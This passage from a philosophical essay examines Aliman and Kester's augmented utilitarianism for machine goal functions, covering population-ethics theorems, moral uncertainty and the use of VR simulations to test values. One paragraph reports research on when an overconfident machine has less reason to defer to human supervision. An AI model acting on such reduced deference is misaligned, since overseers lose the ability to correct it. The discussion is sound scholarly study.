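Aliman and Kester could object that the four transitions differ in more than welfare. Arrhenius answers this kind of objection by comparing only cases that are equal in every other respect. All four futures could come about over centuries through free choices about family size, with no killing or coercion. They also can't say that Anna's state of mind changes between ratings, because they assume in *Requisite Variety* that it stays fixed while she assigns values. Without that assumption, the machine would have no single function to maximise.

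So the reply is too strong. Aliman and Kester have a good case against a single ranking of populations for everyone, everywhere. But the same conflict arises within the ranking of any person who accepts all four principles.

Aliman and Kester could better answer that Arrhenius's conditions are about which population really is better, whereas augmented utilitarianism only describes what people want. If Anna thinks it is bad to add 10,000 billion barely worthwhile lives, she rejects step 1, and the function can record that without contradiction. Many philosophers reject a similar principle. A descriptive function need not satisfy conditions that the people who wrote it do not hold.

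This works for people whose judgements are consistent. No numerical function can accurately describe the judgements of people who hold all four principles, yet Aliman and Kester require accuracy when they argue that the function must match the variety of human moral judgement. How many people hold all four is an empirical question. Some may change their minds about one of the steps when they see that their judgements form a circle, which would make the feedback loop useful. Until then, whoever writes the function is choosing which judgement to override and should say so publicly.

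How much the impossibility theorems matter in practice depends on what the machine is used for. A city's driverless cars will never have to choose between a population of 10 billion and one of 10,000 billion, so the theorems are a poor reason to reject a goal function for them. Eckersley warns against taking too much comfort from this, because bureaucracies already face smaller versions of the same conflicts. The risk is greatest for a system that plans population or resource policy over centuries.

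### The costs of judging from here

Making value depend on the starting point creates a problem even if the theorems do not. Suppose a society in A updates its goals after every change, as the feedback loop requires. It might approve step 1. The enlarged population, most of them at a welfare of 1, would have good reason to approve step 2, and everyone would approve step 3. The society would then have reached a future that the people of A might have rejected outright, with full consent at each stage. A machine that plans several steps ahead could even order the proposals to bring this about. To guard against this, people would have to judge whole sequences of policies before taking the first step, and it would still be unclear why the first generation's view should bind later ones.

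The other problem is that the social sum covers only the participating members of society, so future people count only as far as present people care about them. This is enough to condemn the secret genocide, but not a slow harm to people in the 23rd century that leaves today's voters unmoved. Eckersley similarly warns that systems that learn by pooling the preferences of existing people could lead to a "dictatorship of the present". Democracies share this weakness, and a legislature could add legal limits to protect later generations. But those limits would have to come from a moral view about what present people owe future people, which augmented utilitarianism does not supply.

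### When the machine is unsure

By 2022 the two sides had moved closer together. In *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester list partial orders and probabilities as an alternative to their own way around the theorems. They also allow a weighted sum of several ethical theories, although Eckersley had argued that such combinations do not avoid the theorems.

Aliman and Kester object, however, to giving a machine probabilities for moral values and leaving it to resolve the uncertainty after deployment. People who are 70 per cent confident in a moral view may reasonably act against it, perhaps to test it, or may think of an option that nobody had considered. Aliman and Kester argue that present-day AI cannot do this, so its choice amounts to throwing crooked dice. No person takes part in the decision, and it is hard to say who should be held responsible for it. If a high-stakes decision has to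 be left to chance, Aliman and Kester want a person to throw the dice.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) gives a further reason for caution. A common way to resolve moral uncertainty is to weight each theory's scores by the theory's probability and choose the option with the highest total. Suppose a theory with 99 per cent probability puts option X ahead by 10 points, and a theory with 1 per cent puts option Y ahead by 10,000. Y wins by 100 to 9.9. The paper proves that under this method even a very improbable theory can determine the choice if its stakes are high enough.

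Aliman and Kester make an exception for a system that treats the probabilities as a rough guide and asks a human to decide. This is close to Eckersley's rule of seeking supervision when no option is clearly best, so their objection applies mainly to his other suggestion, that the system pick at random among well-supported options.

More recent work supports the exception but also shows how it could fail. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in a formal model that if people sometimes choose badly, a machine will remain under their supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about what they want. They also show that someone forced to choose between options they cannot compare may choose differently on different days, and will look irrational to the machine. An overconfident machine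 then has less reason to defer. People who rate options for a goal function therefore need to be able to say when they cannot compare them.

The machine also has to recognise hard cases. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared how language models and people allocate donor kidneys. In more than 75 per cent of the responses where people expressed indecision, the models did not. A hospital system with this fault would rarely refer a case to a person when it should. A self-driving car cannot consult anyone in the second before a collision, so people have to settle its hard cases in advance.

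## Does experiencing a simulated future improve moral judgement?

Residents who set the weights in a goal function have to guess what living with the results will be like. Aliman and Kester expect virtual reality (VR) or augmented reality to replace some of that guesswork with experience.

### Why forecasts of feeling go wrong

Aliman and Kester take their vocabulary from a 1997 article by Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin, which distinguishes several kinds of utility. For example, a commuter might take a driverless taxi rather than the bus. An observer can infer from her choice that the taxi is worth more to her, and this inferred value is decision utility. She chose the taxi because she expected a calm ride, and that expectation is predicted utility. How good or bad she feels at each moment of the ride is instant utility, and those moments together make up the ride's experienced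 utility.

These can differ. She may take the taxi out of habit and dislike every minute, and a goal function based on her choices would then give her more of what she dislikes. Instant utility would be a better guide, but nobody can measure it for an event that hasn't happened yet. That leaves her predictions, which depend on what she can imagine. According to the neuroscience Aliman and Kester cite, people imagine a future event by recombining sensations, movements and feelings, much as they relive a past one. Someone who has never stood beside a driverless car has little relevant experience to recombine. Voices of VR's *VR Renaissance in Moral Psychology, Perspectival Thought Experiments in Philosophy* describes the work of the philosopher Erick Ramirez, who similarly argues that people's imagination is too limited for them to know what they would do in a moral dilemma.

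In a simulation, people report a feeling after having it instead of predicting it. Aliman and Kester claim only that these reports are less biased than predictions, which is sensible, because a simulation can correct some errors and not others. It supplies details people would have left out, such as how close the car passes and how little noise it makes. It does much less to correct errors about how reactions change over time. A pedestrian who flinches at the first car may not notice the hundredth, and ten minutes in a headset will not reveal that. Participants also know they can take the headset off, so they may react differently than they would in real life.

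In *Facing Immersive “Post-Truth” in AIVR?* (2020), Aliman and Kester point out that a person in a headset experiences the simulated world while their body is still in a physical room. If the headset makes participants queasy, they will give a lower rating to whatever future they are shown. The article also discusses affective realism, the tendency of feelings to influence what people perceive and to make them confident that they perceive it correctly, even when the feelings have another cause. A vivid simulation may therefore make people surer of their judgements without improving them.

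### The measure

*Requisite Variety* gives a formula for artificially simulated future instant utility, the pleasantness of a simulated event for the people going through it:

U_TotalAS(s, a, s′) ≈ Σₙ ∫ Iₙ(t) dt, with t running from t₀ to T

The event (s, a, s′) is again a starting situation, an action and a result. Iₙ(t) is how pleasant or unpleasant person n feels at time t, and t₀ and T are the start and end of the simulation. The integral adds up one person's feelings over the simulation, and the sum adds these totals across people. Psychologists usually describe basic feeling by its arousal as well as its pleasantness. The formula leaves out arousal, so contentment and excitement score the same if they are equally pleasant.

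Aliman and Kester do not specify a scale, so suppose ratings run from −1 to +1. Three residents experience a simulated street for 10 minutes, and their ratings stay at +0.5, +0.2 and −0.4 throughout. Multiplying each rating by 10 minutes gives 5, 2 and −4, for a total score of 3. If the simulation runs for 20 minutes with the same ratings, the score doubles to 6, although the residents like the street no better. Length matters in real life, where a 20-minute traffic jam is worse than a 10-minute one, but the length of a simulation is up to whoever edits it. If a city compared a long simulation of one policy with a short simulation of another, the difference in scores would partly reflect their running times.

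Dividing by the running time solves this problem, since it gives 0.3 in both cases. It doesn't help with harms that are terrible but brief. Suppose a passenger rates each of the first nine minutes of a simulated drive at +0.5, and the tenth, when the car kills a cyclist, at −1. The total is 4.5 − 1 = 3.5, or 0.35 a minute, compared with 0.5 a minute for the same drive without the death. The measure still rates the fatal drive as fairly pleasant.

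An action can also be unpleasant to experience without being wrong. A passenger may hate sitting still while the car lets an ambulance through, and still think the car should wait. Aliman and Kester describe the score only as a possible component of future well-being, and they use it to check a goal function rather than to write one. After the simulation, a city could easily also ask participants whether the car acted acceptably. When the answers differ from the pleasantness ratings, as they would for both the cyclist and the ambulance, the city should find out why before it changes any weights.

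### Would the test catch the secret genocide?

The test should detect failures like the secret genocide, which the goal function rates as acceptable but people find appalling. Whether it does depends on how someone edits the simulation. The figures below are invented and cover one participant over 10 minutes.

| What the participant experiences | Ratings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The survivors' happy lives only | 10 minutes at +0.6 | +6.0 |
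| The killing, then the survivors' lives | 1 minute at −1, then 9 at −0.5 | −5.5 |
| The survivors' lives, then the killing | 9 minutes at +0.6, then 1 at −1 | +4.4 |

If the simulation leaves out the killing, the participant is as uninformed as the survivors and the genocide passes with a high score. If the simulation shows the killing at the start, everything afterwards feels sinister and the test works. If it shows the killing at the end, the participant gets the same information and may be just as horrified, but the score is still positive because most of the horror comes after the measurement stops.

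A more basic difficulty is that someone has to know about the killing to include it in the simulation. Designers who already know that their goal function permits a genocide can forbid it without having anyone experience it in a simulation. The test is therefore better suited to events that people can foresee but misjudge, such as a car passing close to a child, than to events nobody has thought of.

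A computer is better suited to finding those events because it can run through far more cases than any group of volunteers. *AI-Assisted Ethics?* (2023) proposes this kind of simulation for assistive technology, where the interests of patients and carers may conflict. The simulation systematically varies the starting conditions and works out the consequences, so that designers can compare compromises that would be impractical or immoral to try on real patients. People then judge the results, and must assess the technology again once it is in use. A city could similarly have a computer search for driverless car events that the goal function scores highly, and use the strangest of them for the simulations that residents experience.

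In *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester make the related suggestion that users write rival utility functions and let them compete in a simulated environment, either to educate themselves or to discover values they might want to adopt. Someone who cares mostly about speed could write a function that favours it and see what a city looks like as a result, and an opponent could write another function that exposes the first one's worst results. The chapter cites the *Delphi* article for the use of counterfactual reasoning in simulations but gives no source for the competition between functions, which seems to be a later idea.

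Between the *Delphi* article and the chapter, Aliman and Kester also took their work to virtual reality specialists. In December 2019 they had two papers in a workshop on the ethics of extended reality (XR), which covers virtual reality, augmented reality and mixtures of the two. The workshop was part of a San Diego conference run by the engineering association IEEE, which published the papers as *Extending Socio-Technological Reality for Ethics in Artificial Intelligent Systems* (pages 275–282) and *XR for Augmented Utilitarianism* (pages 283–285) (IEEE, 2019). Werkhoven co-authored the second.

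### Experiments on moral choice in virtual reality

In 2019, Aliman and Kester left the first experiments with their measure to future work, and their 2022 chapter reports none. Other researchers have studied the related question of whether people make different moral choices in VR than on paper.

For *Would you do it?* (2020), Niforatos, Palma and colleagues ran two studies at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, each with 30 people, nearly all students. One used the trolley problem, in which a train is about to kill five people and a bystander can pull a lever to send it down another track, where it will kill one. Each participant faced five versions, in which the person on the other track was a child, a woman, a man, a soldier or an injured man. They answered all five on paper and acted them out in VR, where they could pull a virtual lever with a gesture. Half started on paper and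 half in VR.

Participants pulled the lever in 76.7 per cent of cases on paper and 82 per cent in VR. The researchers conclude that VR encourages utilitarian choices, those that save the larger number. The difference is statistically significant but small, with 115 pulls out of 150 on paper and 123 in VR. Its significance is also less certain than it appears, because the test treats the 150 pairs of answers as independent even though each person gave five. None of the five versions showed a significant difference on its own.

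According to the abstract, VR also amplified a bias towards sparing the young, but the results do not support this. In both formats, participants were much less willing to sacrifice the child than any of the adults. They sacrificed the child in 40 per cent of cases on paper and 50 per cent in VR, and that increase was not significant either. If anything, the child's advantage over the adults was slightly smaller in VR.

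In the other study, participants interrogated a bomber who refused to say where his bombs were. They could choose among psychological pressure, waterboarding, physical torture, a mixture of methods, and several options without torture. In one scenario, the bomber had escaped from prison and planned a new attack. When participants read this scenario on paper, 37.6 per cent walked away from him, nobody chose physical torture and 3.3 per cent chose a mixture of methods. In VR, 13.3 per cent walked away, 33 per cent chose physical torture and 36.6 per cent chose a mixture. Niforatos and colleagues attribute this to a desire for retribution, which they think VR amplified.

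The headset changed more than the vividness of the scene. Participants stood in an interrogation room with a loudly ticking clock and a table of sharp instruments, facing a suspect who would not talk. The researchers acknowledge that some may have tried several torture methods out of curiosity, as people do in a video game. They did not test participants' moral reasoning separately, so it is hard to tell whether the extra torture came from vengeance or a wish to find the bombs. The researchers also count it as evidence of utilitarian thinking.

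Earlier experiments, as Niforatos and colleagues summarise them, do not settle the question. Indrajeet Patil and colleagues found that people made more utilitarian choices in VR on a desktop screen than in text. David Navarrete and colleagues found that people who were more emotionally aroused in a VR trolley problem were less likely to make the utilitarian choice, and that choices overall resembled those in ordinary surveys. Both results could be true if VR makes most people more likely to choose the utilitarian option but makes the most emotionally aroused people less likely to do so. Together, the results make it risky to assume that stronger feelings push everyone's judgement in the same direction.

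More recent work uses more elaborate scenes. In the pilot for *Whom to Save?* (2024), participants made a series of rescue decisions under time pressure in a realistic virtual setting. The early results suggest that choices vary with the surroundings as well as with personality, including psychopathic traits. This is useful for psychologists, but it is a problem for a city that wants to learn what its residents value, because their answers might change with the setting.

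None of this establishes whether simulation improves moral judgement. The participants who tortured the bomber in VR may have understood the emergency better than they did on paper, or they may have been carried away by it. Telling the two apart would require an independent standard of judgement, which augmented utilitarianism lacks.

Aliman and Kester's narrower claim, that simulation corrects people's predictions of how they will feel, is much easier to test. Suppose a city is about to introduce a driverless shuttle. Half of a group of volunteers read a description and the other half ride in a simulation, and all predict how pleasant they will find the shuttle. Three months after it starts running, researchers measure how pleasant the volunteers find it. If the simulation group's predictions were closer, that would support the claim. The comparison of dilemmas on paper and in VR could not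 show this, because no participants went on to experience the real event.

Aliman and Kester also hope that immersive technology will make people kinder by encouraging some forms of empathy. Niforatos and colleagues warn against treating VR as an easy way to increase empathy, although they cite evidence that it can do so. Part of the problem is that "empathy" covers several things, including what Ramirez distinguishes as empathic contagion, in which one person catches another's feeling. A pleasantness rating could pick this up, but a person can catch a pedestrian's fear without understanding what the pedestrian needs. Empathy also tends to favour whoever is in the scene. If a city simulates the street only from the passenger's seat, more empathy could make its goal function worse for pedestrians.

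### Harm to participants

A simulation is useful to Aliman and Kester only if people react to it much as they would to the real event. But if putting volunteers through an event would be wrong, it is hard to see why putting them through an equally frightening copy would be acceptable. Philosophers have posed this as a dilemma for VR research: a mild simulation does not show how people would respond to the real event, but a convincing one may be too cruel to run.

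The dilemma matters little for most of what a driverless car does, because volunteers can safely experience a late arrival, a sudden stop or a car that passes too close. It is much more serious for the catastrophes that worry people about advanced AI, which are also the events people have experienced least. Severe distress may also spoil the results. *Self++* (2026), a proposal for AI assistance in extended reality, points out a gap in policy on how such systems should treat users whose judgement is impaired by causes such as acute stress, drowsiness, medication and alcohol. A realistic simulated disaster could put participants under acute stress and impair their judgement while researchers record their values.

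Studies usually protect volunteers by letting them stop whenever they like, but this distorts the score. If a scene lasts 20 minutes and a participant rates it at −0.8 throughout, she contributes −16. If she is so upset that she leaves after two minutes, she contributes only −1.6. People who find a future unbearable would therefore lower its score less than people who dislike it but stay to the end. Researchers would have to count each early exit as a strong objection in itself.

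### Who builds the simulation

Whoever builds a simulation decides what participants see, from whose point of view and with what soundtrack. For this reason, *Self++* describes its system as "not a moral optimiser". Its aim is more modest than ethical enhancement. It is meant to help people act on what they already endorse, and they should be able to inspect and undo its influence. *Self++* acknowledges that even this approach is not value-free.

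Generative AI makes the problem harder. *Self++* predicts that XR systems will produce personalised images, adaptive sound and one-off environments. If the software shows Anna a sunny street and Ben a dark one because it has learned what holds each person's attention, their ratings refer to different events and there is no point in adding them up. Personalisation may suit entertainment, but a public test should give everyone the same scene, or vary it at random and publish the variations.

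The measurements are also sensitive. *A Manifesto to Responsibly Extend Reality Into Virtual Realms*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that people should regard immersive technology as surveillance technology because it needs a constant supply of user data, including biometric data. Aliman and Kester's test would add a record of how each participant felt, moment by moment, about contested political choices. A government could use these records to improve its policies, or to learn which scenes make people accept a policy they would otherwise reject.

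In later work, Aliman and Kester consider deliberate abuse. In *Malicious Design in AIVR, Falsehood and Cybersecurity-oriented Immersive Defenses* (2020), they examine how someone could use deepfakes, convincing AI-generated forgeries, to spread disinformation through immersive journalism. As a defence, they suggest immersive design fictions, in which people act out imagined attacks to prepare for real ones. In their article on "post-truth", they add that fake experiences could plant hard-to-detect false memories and corrupt the records that historians and courts rely on. They do not think this would make truth inaccessible. They argue that observation never gave people direct access to truth, and that forgeries make exposing false claims slower but not impossible.

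This reassurance is weaker for simulations of the future. A journalist can check a fake report of yesterday's riot against witnesses and other recordings, but no such evidence exists yet for a simulation of traffic in 2040. People can only examine the model behind the simulation and judge whether its assumptions are plausible, and a resident who has just watched a simulated car kill a child may be too upset to do that.

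In a later paper, *VR, Deepfakes and Epistemic Security* (2022), Aliman and Kester propose using the same technology for protection. People would train in VR to deal with deepfakes, and AI would help security researchers think of new kinds of attack. They lay out a theoretical basis for this research, using AI-generated text as their example. Such training might make residents more alert to forgeries, but they would not learn from it which of two honest simulations leaves out something important.

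The risk is now relevant to government. The Council of Europe (2026) held a conference on immersive technologies in Strasbourg in May 2026, and the preface to its proceedings describes the technologies' growing effect on how people deal with public authorities and take part in democratic life. If a city uses simulations to set the goals of its machines, the competition between rival functions in *Moral programming* suggests a better safeguard than trusting a single builder. Cyclists, parents, taxi firms and the transport department could each commission a simulation of the same policy from the same published model. Residents would try more than one, and if their ratings changed with the builder, the city would know that the ratings reflected the presentation as well as the policy.
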